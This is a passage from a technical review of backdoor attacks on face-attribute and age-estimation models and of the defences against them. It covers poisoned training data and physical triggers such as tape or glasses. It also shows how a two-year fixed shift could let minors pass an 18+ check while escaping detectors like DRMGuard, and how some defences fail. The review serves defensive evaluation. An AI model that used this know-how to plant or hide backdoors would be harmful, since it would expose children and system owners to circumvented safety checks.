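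An extra term in the attack pushed other people away from the target class and lowered the last column to 3.9% and 2.5%, but it barely changed the results for similar objects. The researchers chose those objects by their own judgement, so the 50.8% shows that the problem exists but not how common it would be in daily life. As with Wenger and colleagues' bandana, a backdoor can react to a broader category than the attacker intended.

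### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without further assumptions nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature by examining the training data. Many defences treat poisoned images as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. In that field, statisticians assume that most of the data come from a distribution with a known structure and look for points that don't fit. But nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. If hats can appear on cats, a set of cats in hats might be an attack or an oddity of the collection.

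Two demonstrations on ImageNet support this. In the first, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the model towards "cat". The second used unmodified training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture could still make the model predict "tennis ball", which would count as a backdoor by most definitions.

The argument applies to a defender who has only the dataset and assumes nothing about it. A record of who edited the images would show whether the data was poisoned, and a comparison with trusted data might too. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, for example, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) search for accessories such as green sunglasses or a red hat.

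Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by how much the model's output changes when one more training image contains the feature. Let g(k) be the average output on images with the feature, for instance a score for the labelled class, when k training images contain it. The strength is then:

g(k + 1) − g(k)

A trigger tends to score highly because a few more poisoned images quickly make the backdoor more reliable, whereas one more example of a weak feature such as grass has little effect. The researchers argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the attacker's trigger.

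In a large dataset of faces labelled by age, this measure would probably rank grey hair low, since the thousandth example adds almost nothing. A rare but legitimate cue could rank high. If only 30 people in the data wear hearing aids, and all of them are over 60, each additional example might matter as much as a poisoned one. Deleting those images would remove useful information about a small group of older people.

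Outside knowledge is also less decisive for attribute classifiers than for face recognisers. The owner of a face recogniser can safely assume that a hat should never determine someone's name, but because glasses may be relevant to age, the owner of an age classifier can assume only that they shouldn't outweigh everything else. In the invented dataset, glasses multiply the odds of being over 60 by ten. If the factor in a trusted survey were three, the owner would know that the dataset was unrepresentative, but the cause could be an attacker or data collection that included too few young people in glasses. In either case, a classifier that labels a ten-year-old in glasses "60 and over" needs retraining on better data.

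## Age predicted as a number

Many age estimators are regression models, which return a number, such as 19.3 years, instead of an age range. A shop or website then compares the number with a legal limit. Regression models have no classes, so an attacker can't choose a target class and has to define the backdoor differently.

### Fixed values and fixed shifts

The trigger can move the output to a fixed value t, such as 30 years, whoever is in the picture. Or it can move the output by a fixed amount d, so that everyone seems, say, two years older than the model would otherwise estimate. With f for the model and A(x, s) for the image x with the trigger s, the two kinds of backdoor are:

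- fixed value: f(A(x, s)) ≈ t
- fixed shift: f(A(x, s)) ≈ f(x) + d

In the bachelor's thesis *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Using the WaNet Method*, written at Delft University of Technology, Styslavski (2024) defines a backdoor as any change an attacker chooses to make to the model's ordinary output.

A network with a fixed-value backdoor can ignore the face once it detects the trigger. With a fixed shift, it still has to estimate the age, which is presumably harder to learn. But a fixed shift would be less conspicuous, because a 16-year-old estimated at 18 looks like an ordinary mistake, while a run of customers all estimated at exactly 30 might attract attention.

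### Tolerances and average errors

A model that returns decimals will almost never output exactly 30, so the attack success rate needs a tolerance τ. An attack on an image then succeeds if:

|f(A(x, s)) − t| ≤ τ

The tolerance counts near misses as successes, much as one-off accuracy does for age ranges. If the target is 30 and the model outputs 26, the attack fails with a tolerance of three years and succeeds with five. There is no standard tolerance. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which studies adversarial examples, lets an attack move an age estimate by at most four years. That is a small change on a scale from 0 to 100, but it can raise an estimate from 15 to 19, so that a minor is taken for an adult.

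Average errors don't need a tolerance. Three of them are useful, with y(x) for the person's correct age:

- clean error: the average of |f(x) − y(x)| on images without the trigger
- attack error: the average of |f(A(x, s)) − t| on images with the trigger
- triggered error: the average of |f(A(x, s)) − y(x)| on the same images

If the target age is 30 and the model predicts 28 for an image of a 12-year-old with the trigger, the attack error is 2 years and the triggered error is 16 years. A successful fixed-value attack has a low clean error and a low attack error.

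Attack error and success rate can rank attacks differently. In another Delft bachelor's thesis, *Full Image Backdoor Attacks on Gaze Estimation Networks* (Surdykowski, 2025), one trigger had an attack error of 1.37° and brought predictions within 5° of the target 97% of the time. A stronger version of the trigger had a larger attack error, 1.81°, but a slightly higher success rate, 98%.

Gulyás (2025), in *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, counted any head pose within 10° of facing forward as a success, and about 27% of the dataset already met that condition. In one test, a weak trigger had an attack success rate of 28% but moved only 4% of the other images into the target range. The no-trigger target rate therefore matters as much when a model predicts a number as when it predicts a class.

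### A threshold of 18

Suppose a website admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 18. For people of any given age, its estimates follow a bell curve around the correct age, with a standard deviation of two years. The mean absolute error on clean images is then 1.6 years, slightly lower than the 1.9 years Innovatrics achieved on mugshots. Now suppose a backdoor adds two years to every estimate when the trigger is present.

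| Correct age | Admitted without trigger | Admitted with trigger | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 2% | 16% | 14% |
| 16 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| 17 | 31% | 69% | 38% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The average error only rises from 1.6 to 2.3 years, yet the website now admits more than two thirds of 17-year-olds. The trigger changes a decision only when the ordinary estimate is between 16 and 18. For a threshold c and a shift d, the condition is:

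c − d ≤ f(x) < c

If the ages in a test set were spread evenly from 0 to 80, this would apply to about one face in 40. An overall figure of 2.5% of decisions changed by the trigger would not show how badly the check failed for 17-year-olds, so each age near the threshold needs its own figure, as each age range does.

A safety margin works well against a small shift. If the website required an estimate of at least 25, the same trigger would get only about one 17-year-old in 740 through. The margin would do little against a fixed-value backdoor with a target of 30.

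### A direct test on age

*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested a backdoor on an age estimator of this kind. The estimator was a small network trained on 33,432 photographs of people aged 20 to 50. The trigger was a second picture mixed faintly into the whole image (α = 0.15), and every poisoned image was labelled "20 years".

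The researchers mainly studied which images to poison. They compared choosing images at random with a method that repeatedly trains a model and keeps the poisoned images on which its error fluctuates most. They measured how far predictions were from the target using root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Poisoned images per 100 clean ones | Distance from target, random choice | Distance from target, selected images |
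|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 years | 2.03 years |
| 2 | 2.28 years | 1.51 years |

If the ages were spread evenly from 20 to 50, a perfect estimator without a backdoor would be about 17 years from the target on this measure, so the trigger worked. The figures also set a minimum for the attack success rate, because the share of images that miss the target by more than a tolerance τ can't exceed (distance / τ)². With a tolerance of five years, at least 46% of the attacks succeeded in the weakest case and at least 91% in the strongest, and the real rates were probably higher.

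The estimator was poor, with a clean root-mean-square error of 7.59 years. If the ages were evenly spread, a model that predicted 35 for everyone would score 8.7. The trigger therefore had little evidence to override, as in the older experiment on age ranges. The target was also the youngest age in the data, whereas someone trying to pass an age check wants to look older. The training set included nobody under 20, so the test can't show how well a trigger would work on children.

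An attacker might need far fewer images in principle. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough for linear regression, but that is a much simpler model, and the proof assumes the attacker knows how the victim trains it.

### White tape and gaze direction

The most detailed evidence on continuous outputs comes from gaze estimators, which take a photograph of a face and predict the direction of the person's gaze. An earlier paper, *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021), reported attack success rates above 90%, but its model took lists of five numbers instead of images.

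In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and Liu (2025) tested five digital attacks on MPIIFaceGaze, a collection of 45,000 photographs of 15 people. The triggers included a red patch, a slight warping of the image and patterns that differed from image to image. When a trigger was present, the estimated gaze was 0.7° to 3.3° from the direction the attacker had chosen and 14° to 16° from where people were really looking.

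For the physical test, the researchers pasted white squares onto photographs from a larger collection and trained a model to predict a straight-ahead gaze whenever a square was present. Four volunteers then looked at the corners of a computer screen, with and without a piece of white tape on their faces. Without the tape, the model's estimates were on average 10° to 19° from straight ahead, depending on the person. With the tape, they were 1.0° to 1.7° away, so training on pasted squares had evidently made the model respond to real tape as well.

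### Searching for a trigger without a target

For each class, defences such as Neural Cleanse look for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a continuous output has infinitely many possible targets, so a defence can't try them all.

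This objection is weaker for age than for gaze. Age is a single number, so covering 0 to 100 in one-year steps would take only 101 searches, far fewer than for a recogniser of 2,622 people. But a trigger that moves every predicted age to 30 also moves it close to 29 and 31, so the real target might not stand out.

Their other objection concerns defences that look for a few compromised neurons. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few strongly activated neurons can determine its prediction. A regression model adds up the contributions of all the neurons in its last hidden layer, so removing a few of them may leave the backdoor working.

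The researchers' alternative, DRMGuard, uses the fact that a fixed-value backdoor gives many different faces the same output. It works as follows:

1. Separate the final layer from the rest of the network. If the earlier layers turn a face into a list of numbers h, the final layer computes w · h + b, which equals |w| |h| cos α + b. Here w holds the layer's weights, b is a constant and α is the angle between w and h.
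2. Use the angle as a sign of a backdoor. In tests with four attacks on gaze and head pose, α varied less than a tenth as much across faces with the trigger as across faces without it.
3. Train a second network to alter clean images so that this total becomes small: λ₁ · variance of the outputs + average change to the images + λ₂ · (variance of α after the change / variance of α before it). The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.
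4. Block a shortcut. The second network can make all the outputs alike by spoiling the eyes, which would work on any gaze estimator. DRMGuard therefore limits changes to the pixels that affect the output most.
5. Flag the model if the average change is below a threshold, set at 3% of the total pixel values of the brightest clean image.
6. Repair a flagged model by adding the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeping their correct labels and retraining on them together with the unaltered images.

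Du and colleagues trained ten clean and ten backdoored models for each test. On MPIIFaceGaze, DRMGuard detected all ten backdoored models for every attack and wrongly flagged one clean model, an accuracy of 95%. With WaNet's warping trigger, accuracy was 100% and 85% on two head-pose datasets, but only 70% on ColumbiaGaze, where DRMGuard missed two backdoored models and flagged four clean ones. When the researchers removed step 4 or the angle term in step 3, DRMGuard flagged every model.

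They also adapted Neural Cleanse to search for the target and the trigger together. Across all the attacks on MPIIFaceGaze, this version scored 0.379 at ranking the models, where random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. DRMGuard scored 1.000, so every backdoored model needed a smaller change than every clean one, and the false alarm arose only because the threshold was misplaced. Someone checking a single downloaded model has no ranking and must rely on the threshold.

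### Larger tests and repairs

SecureGaze uses essentially the same method, and Du and colleagues tested it on more models. They set the threshold two standard deviations below the average change that ten clean models needed. SecureGaze caught all 100 backdoored models on MPIIFaceGaze and 99 of 100 on the larger GazeCapture collection. It wrongly flagged three of 20 clean models on MPIIFaceGaze and two of 20 on GazeCapture.

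The reported average accuracies of 92.5% and 94.5% give equal weight to clean and backdoored models. Real backdoors are presumably much rarer. If ten models in every thousand had a backdoor, the error rates on MPIIFaceGaze would mean ten correct alarms and about 150 false ones. Checking a model takes only about 12 minutes on a desktop computer, but an alarm would need further investigation.

The 2024 paper compares several ways of repairing a gaze estimator with a WaNet backdoor. A good repair raises the attack error and lowers the triggered error.

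| Repair | Attack error | Triggered error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3° | 15.9° |
| DRMGuard | 15.4° | 3.3° |
| Retraining on clean images | 14.0° | 4.3° |
| Fine-pruning | 6.7° | 16.8° |
| ANP | 4.9° | 13.1° |

Fine-pruning and ANP, which remove suspicious neurons, did badly, as the researchers had predicted. Ordinary retraining did almost as well as DRMGuard. Both methods used a tenth of the dataset, or about 4,500 correctly labelled photographs, which the owner of a downloaded model might not have. SecureGaze also repaired the model that reacted to white tape. Afterwards, the model's estimates for people wearing the tape were 8° to 17° from straight ahead, close to its estimates without tape.

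An attacker who knows about the defence can train the backdoor to keep α varying normally. A mild version of this raised the attack error from 1.5° to 5.4° without evading SecureGaze. A stronger version cut detection accuracy to 67.5%, but its attack error was 10.8°, which Du and colleagues consider ineffective, although its estimates were still 12.8° from the truth. Precision matters if the attacker needs one particular gaze direction, but an attacker who only needs an age estimate above 18 can aim for 40 and still succeed with a large error.

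Both defences would probably miss a fixed shift. If a trigger adds two years to every estimate, the outputs vary as much as before, so nothing guides the search in step 3 toward that trigger.

### Rotated landmarks

The closest published attack to a fixed shift targets face detectors, which locate the landmarks used to straighten a photograph before it reaches an age estimator. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors to report all five landmarks (the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth) rotated by 30° when a face carried the trigger. The wrong positions differ for every face, so the network has to locate the landmarks and then move them.

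An attack counted as successful if the predicted landmarks were closer to the rotated positions than to the real ones. This rule needs no error tolerance, but it suits large changes better than small ones. In the website example, an estimate for a 17-year-old would count as a success if it was closer to 19 than to 17, and 31% of estimates would be even without a trigger.

The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on two networks when the trigger was a blue square and the poisoning rate was 5%. Both networks still found ordinary faces as reliably as clean detectors did. With faint stripes as the trigger, the attack succeeded 92% and 98% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 1%, all but one version failed, and that one succeeded 58% of the time. Printed triggers were also less dependable, because the landmarks flickered between their real and rotated positions.

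The rotated landmarks caused the software to misalign the face, which affected the next model, a liveness check that nobody had tampered with. It wrongly accepted about 35% of fake faces after the attack with the square and 98% after the one with stripes. Le Roux and colleagues give no matching figure for a clean detector, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the misalignment.

They did not connect an age estimator to the detector. A crooked face would probably make the estimator less accurate, but the attacker would have little control over whether people seemed older or younger.

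The researchers suggest two countermeasures, comparing the landmarks with those from a second detector and checking that they form a plausible face, for instance with the eyes above the nose. The second detector looks more useful here, because a 30° rotation on an upright face normally leaves both eyes above the nose, so that check would miss it.

### From gaze to age

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a digital trigger can control an age estimate. A physical trigger for age is also plausible, because white tape worked as a trigger for gaze, and the network only has to detect the tape, whatever its output represents. Glasses or a beard would be harder to assess as triggers for age than for gaze, because they can change an age estimate even without a backdoor.

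The defences are less certain to carry over. Step 4 of DRMGuard accounts for gaze depending mostly on the eyes. An age estimator may use wrinkles, hair and the shape of the whole face, so limiting changes to sensitive pixels could also hide a trigger placed on them. The threshold would also need resetting, since Du and colleagues had to raise it from 3% to 5% for head pose. An owner would have to train several clean age estimators to find the right value.

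The gaze results may also somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness. The researchers split MPIIFaceGaze randomly by image, so photographs of the same 15 people probably appeared in both training and testing. An age estimator has to work on people it wasn't trained on, and its labels are often guesses. The clean gaze estimator was off by only 2.35°, while the target was typically about 15° from the true gaze direction, so the trigger's effect was easy to see. In the age experiment, the ordinary error was nearly half the typical distance to the target.

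Some age estimators assign a probability to each age from 0 to 100 and predict the probability-weighted average. A defender who can see the probabilities could check each of the 101 classes for a backdoor. But an attacker could move the average without changing which age is most likely, for example by shifting a little probability from the teens to the forties.

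## Defences, and why attribute classifiers weaken some of them

A defence can inspect the training data, the finished model or each incoming image. The choice depends partly on access, since a company that downloads an age classifier usually can't see its training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences. Nearly 60% of the defences work on an already trained model, and another 33% intervene during training.

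Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes that modern networks rarely confuse. An age classifier may have fewer classes and misclassify far more clean images, so a defence that works on digit classifiers can fail on age classifiers for reasons unrelated to the attacker's skill.

### Errors that gather in one class

Liu and colleagues proposed a simple check on the finished model. The owner runs the model on ordinary photographs and counts how many of its wrong answers went to each class. The errors of their clean face recogniser were spread almost evenly over the 2,622 names. After the attack, a disproportionate share of the errors went to the target person's name.

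The check suits a recogniser because errors spread evenly would give each name only 0.04% of the total, so a name that receives 5% stands out. With eight age ranges, an even share is already 12.5%, and a clean age classifier is unlikely to spread its errors evenly. Liu and colleagues report similar patterns in their other models, but their chart covers only the recogniser. Pasquini and Böhme later found that the backdoored age classifier put almost all the faces it misclassified in the 0–2 range.

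An unbalanced training set can produce this sign without any attack. If a test has 100 faces from each of eight age ranges, and a clean classifier gets 56 right in each, it makes 352 errors. If most of the training photographs showed people aged 25 to 32, the classifier may choose that range whenever it is unsure. If half the errors on faces from the other seven ranges go there, 25–32 collects 154 errors, or 44% of the total.

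Even balanced training data would not spread errors evenly. If every error landed in a neighbouring range, split equally where there are two neighbours, the ranges 4–6 and 48–53 would each receive 66 errors, the four ranges between them 44 each, and the two at the ends 22 each.

In a binary classifier, errors can go to only two classes. A gender classifier that mistakes 20 women for men and 10 men for women puts two thirds of its errors in one class, which is hardly evidence of an attack.

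Using the order of the age ranges, as one-off accuracy does, would improve the check, because errors that jump several ranges into the same class are more suspicious than errors between neighbouring ranges. Comparing the errors with those of a clean model trained on similar data would also help. But neither version would catch a backdoor that leaves the ordinary errors unchanged. *Neural Cleanse* reports that the original check consistently failed on one of its backdoored traffic-sign models.

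### The smallest trigger for each class

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that sends almost every image to a given class. It builds this change from a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − m) · old pixel + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search adjusts both to minimise this total:

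error in reaching the class + λ · sum of m over all pixels

λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes, and the method adjusts it so that more than 99% of the images are still classified as the target class. The sum of m measures the size of the trigger. If the model has a backdoor, the target class should need an unusually small trigger, because the attacker has built a shortcut to it.

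To decide what counts as unusually small, the method compares each size with the median. It takes the distance of every size from the median, and the median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The score is:

|smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A score above 2 flags the model.

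In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2. Four of the six were face recognisers, each trained to identify between 65 and 2,622 people, and none of the six classified attributes. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in pretrained image networks, still includes the test among its defences.

Having few classes makes the search much faster. It took 14.6 seconds per class on a recogniser of 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. At that speed, eight age ranges would take about two minutes. The owner could also search each pair of source and target classes separately, which helps to find a backdoor that works only on one group, such as 15- to 20-year-olds. This would take 56 searches for eight age ranges, compared with almost 6.9 million for a recogniser of 2,622 people.

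### Why a binary classifier always passes

With two classes, the score comes out the same whatever the search finds. Let the two trigger sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b:

- The median is (a + b) / 2.
- Both sizes are (b − a) / 2 from the median, so the MAD is also (b − a) / 2.
- The score is [(b − a) / 2] / [1.4826 × (b − a) / 2] = 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67.

The trigger sizes cancel out of the score, so a gender classifier that needs a trigger of 5 pixels for "woman" and 500 for "man" scores 0.67, as does one that needs 240 and 260. A cut-off of 2 therefore passes every binary classifier, and a cut-off below 0.67 would flag them all. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) published this proof in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and concluded that the method does not apply to binary classifiers.

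This rules out the standard score for any single yes-or-no attribute in CelebA and for a model that only predicts whether someone is over 18. Researchers still use such tasks. Cerreta and Costa, for instance, divided UTKFace into people aged 25 or under and people over 25.

The search still produces two triggers, so only the score fails. An owner could compare the size of each trigger with the sizes of those found for the same class in several clean classifiers trained for the same task. A trigger of 5 pixels would stand out if those from the clean classifiers were about 200 pixels.

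With three classes, the score can vary but isn't reliable. If the triggers for a clean model's classes are 60, 100 and 105 pixels, the median is 100 and the MAD is only 5, so the score is 40 / 7.4, or 5.4. The model fails the test because two of the triggers happen to be nearly the same size.

### Three invented age classifiers

With eight classes, the score can work well, but it depends on how much the clean classes differ from one another. The table gives the size in pixels of the smallest trigger for each age range in three invented models. The first two have a backdoor with "60–100" as the target class, and the third has none.

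| Age range | Backdoor, other ranges similar | Backdoor, other ranges uneven | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 120 | 150 | 120 |
| 4–6 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| 8–13 | 105 | 110 | 105 |
| 15–20 | 95 | 70 | 95 |
| 25–32 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| 38–43 | 90 | 55 | 80 |
| 48–53 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 60–100 | **30** | **30** | 100 |
| Median | 97.5 | 80 | 97.5 |
| MAD | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Score | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

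The score correctly flags the first model. It misses the second, although the backdoor's trigger is just as small, because the sizes for the clean ranges vary so much. It wrongly flags the third, where 25–32 is easy to reach only because the model tends to predict that range for uncertain cases. This tendency can therefore cause mistakes in Neural Cleanse as well as in the error check.

Changing the cut-off doesn't solve this. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) found that a lower cut-off flagged too many clean models. For one group of backdoors, the scores of backdoored and clean models overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them clearly.

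A small trigger may also exist without an attack. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse found a trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. In an age classifier, the smallest change that produces the prediction "60–100" might resemble wrinkles or reading glasses, and some attributes need very little change. Nguyen and Tran found that the triggers for CelebA were tiny even in clean models, and attributed this to the subtle differences between faces.

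*Neural Cleanse* suggests that the method can detect larger triggers in models with more classes, because images need larger changes to be misclassified into a clean class. It could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on the recogniser of 1,283 people, but only up to 18% on ten handwritten digits. With 43 traffic signs, though, the limit was only slightly higher than for the digits, at about 19%.

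Neural Cleanse may also be less reliable on newer networks. Qiu and colleagues tested four large networks on two datasets, with a simple trigger covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the backdoored model correctly in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two combinations and passed both in five. The researchers suspect that deeper networks represent images too abstractly for the search to recover the trigger.

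### Searching for accessories

Neural Cleanse tends to find scattered pixels that nobody could wear, so Raj and colleagues added a second step. Their method computes a rough trigger for each class, then compares it with pictures of hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. It pastes each accessory onto clean faces where it best matches the rough trigger, and flags the model if it assigns more than 80% of those faces to the class.

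The tests used face recognisers, each with one of 50 accessories as its trigger. The accessories in the search collection were similar to the real triggers but not identical. The search placed an object of the right type and colour among its top five candidates in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for trying every object in many positions. With 101 unrelated objects added to the collection, the figures fell to 68% and 38%.

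The method was much worse at deciding whether a network had a backdoor. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it detected 94% of the backdoors but also flagged half the clean networks. Raj and colleagues suggest that the flagged clean networks had accidental backdoors, meaning accessories they had learned to associate with a particular person. Finding these is useful, but it doesn't help an owner determine whether someone tampered with the model.

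On attribute classifiers, false alarms would probably be more common, because glasses or a false moustache can change even a clean model's prediction. The 80% threshold is also easier to reach. If half the test faces already belong to the target class, an accessory needs to convert only 60% of the others. The owner should therefore try the same accessories on a clean model and exclude faces in the target class from the test.

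### Removing idle neurons

Fine-pruning is meant to repair a model without finding the trigger. The owner runs clean images through the model and measures how strongly each neuron in a chosen layer responds. Neurons that stay nearly idle may respond only to the trigger, so the owner removes them, starting with the least active, and then briefly retrains the model on clean images. According to Abad and colleagues, fine-pruning and STRIP, which checks incoming images, are among the three defences researchers most often use for comparison.

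Pruning assumes that the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. This is plausible when the trigger is a coloured square that never occurs in clean photographs, but much less so when it is glasses, makeup or thick eyebrows, because an attribute classifier may need the same neurons for its ordinary task. Those neurons would be active on clean faces, so pruning would leave them in place.

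Pruning could also remove useful neurons. If only 1% of the clean images show people over 80, a neuron that responds to very old faces will have a low average activation. The owner could reduce this risk by using the same number of images from every age range.

*Neural Cleanse* chose neurons differently, removing those that responded most to the trigger it had reconstructed. On Liu and colleagues' face recogniser with the square trigger, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger, which activated different neurons, still worked 87.3% of the time. An owner who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had worked.

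### Retraining a suspect model

The same recogniser was easier to repair by retraining. One pass through a tenth of the original data, with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of the images and every label correct, reduced the attack success rate from 99.9% to 3.7% and raised clean accuracy from 70.8% to 79.2%. Retraining on clean images alone reduced the attack success rate to 10.9%, and to 0% for the version with the watermark. On four models whose backdoors came from poisoned training data, retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93%.

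This suggests that ordinary retraining on correctly labelled faces might remove the original age backdoor, which the attackers built in the same way as the one in the recogniser. Retraining would probably do little against a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data.

There appear to be no published results for newer repair methods on CelebA or UTKFace. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) comes closest to faces, with tests that use sunglasses, masks and tattoos as triggers. Its method discourages the model from moving its internal representation of an image towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of the Trojan attack from 100% to 6.8%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 93.0% to 83.6%. Ordinary retraining left the attack's success rate at 99.9%. Against WaNet, the method reduced the attack success rate from 97.6% to 2.4% and lowered accuracy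 by only 1.4 points.

A repaired model's overall accuracy can hide damage to one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a repair on CIFAR-100 that reduced the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points. In each of three runs, however, the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy. If one of C equally large classes loses δ points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only δ / C.

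Having few classes helps the defender here. With equally sized classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.25 points if there are 100 classes, 3.1 if there are eight and 12.5 if there are two. The advantage disappears if the damaged class is rare. If people over 60 make up 2% of the test set, the same loss lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. Gains in other age ranges can also offset the loss, so the owner needs the accuracy for every age range before and after the repair.

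A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a repair is permanent. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone could return.

### Blending each incoming image

STRIP checks images while the model is in use. It blends each incoming photograph with several clean ones from different classes and checks how much the predictions vary. They should vary for an ordinary face, but if the photograph contains a strong trigger, the model may keep predicting the target class whichever clean photograph is blended in.

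STRIP measures this variation by entropy. If the model gives class i a probability of pᵢ, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the model's prediction is zero when the model is certain and highest when all the classes are equally likely. The defence raises an alarm when the average entropy over the blended pictures is unusually low.

The maximum entropy is log₂ of the number of classes, which is 11.4 bits for 2,622 names, 3 for eight age ranges and 1 for a binary classifier. With fewer classes, the entropies of ordinary and suspicious images can differ less, and predictions are more likely to agree by chance. If a binary classifier answered "adult" for 80% of blended pictures, and its answers were independent, ten blends of an ordinary face would all get the same answer about 11% of the time. With eight equally likely classes, this would almost never happen.

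Uncertainty that has nothing to do with a backdoor can distort the results of STRIP, as it does those of the error check. A model that predicts 25–32 for any confusing picture will keep predicting it for blended faces, so clean photographs may look suspicious. If the owner then lowers the threshold to avoid false alarms, more images with the trigger will go undetected.

### The three defences on CelebA

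Nguyen and Tran tested Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and STRIP on WaNet, using their eight-class version of CelebA. All three defences failed:

| Defence | Result on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The backdoored model scored below the cut-off of 2 |
| Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, however many neurons they removed |
| STRIP | Images with the trigger had about the same range of entropy as clean images |

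These results show little about attributes in particular, because the defences also failed on digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch, but WaNet moves existing pixels, and Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet's training to pass Neural Cleanse. STRIP blends images together, which destroys the warping it is supposed to detect.

The fine-pruning result also needs some care, because the CelebA model started with a clean accuracy of 79% and an attack success rate of 99%. Even with no loss of clean accuracy, pruning would have had to lower the attack success rate by more than 20 points to bring it below clean accuracy. On traffic signs, both figures started at about 99%. It would be fairer to compare the tasks by how much pruning reduced the attack success rate and how much it reduced clean accuracy.

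A better test of whether attribute classification weakens the defences would run all three on CelebA against a plain coloured square, which they should handle more easily. If they caught the square on traffic signs but missed it on CelebA, the type of task would be a likely reason.

### Lipstick, eyebrows and sunglasses

*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) compares the three defences on models that recognise 1,283 people, using triggers that resemble facial features. It also introduces a defence that keeps the suspect model's feature extractor and trains a new classifier on top with clean images. The system flags an incoming image if the new classifier and the original disagree about it, or if the image's features look unlike those of any class.

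The table shows how often the attack still succeeded. For STRIP, it shows how often images with the trigger passed a check that rejected 3% of clean images. The last three rows come from one network with three triggers for the same target person.

| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | STRIP | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.9% | 38% | 95.9% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
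| Lipstick | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.5% | 18.4% | 2.9% |
| Lipstick, one of three | 92.1% | 0% | 45.0% | 11.7% | 1.9% |
| Eyebrows, one of three | 92.2% | 0% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 0.03% |
| Sunglasses, one of three | 100% | 8.6% | 94.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

Fine-pruning did worst overall, which is consistent with the idea that natural-looking triggers activate the same neurons as ordinary faces. Neural Cleanse's results are inflated because the researchers supplied the identity of the target person. Their own defence was the most consistent, but it lowered clean accuracy from 97.7% to 88.0% in the sunglasses test. They attribute such losses to having only nine clean images per person to train the new classifier.

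An age classifier would have many more images per class, but disagreement between two classifiers would be a weaker warning sign. If both were right 56% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the seven wrong ranges, they would agree on about 34% of ordinary faces and the system would flag the other 66%. The real false-alarm rate should be much lower, because both classifiers use the same feature extractor and would share many mistakes. Counting only disagreements of two or more age ranges would reduce false alarms further, but it would miss a trigger that shifts the predicted age by just one range.

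### Smoothing the image

Another option is to alter every image before the model classifies it, in the hope of damaging the trigger more than the face. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it. Liu and colleagues tried this on their face recogniser, with a trigger that covered 7% of the image at 30% transparency.

| Smoothing window | Clean accuracy | ASR, people the model knows | ASR, strangers |
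|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.75% | 83.65% | 100% |
| 2 pixels | 70.65% | 71.75% | 100% |
| 4 pixels | 69.2% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 8 pixels | 63.9% | 47.2% | 97% |

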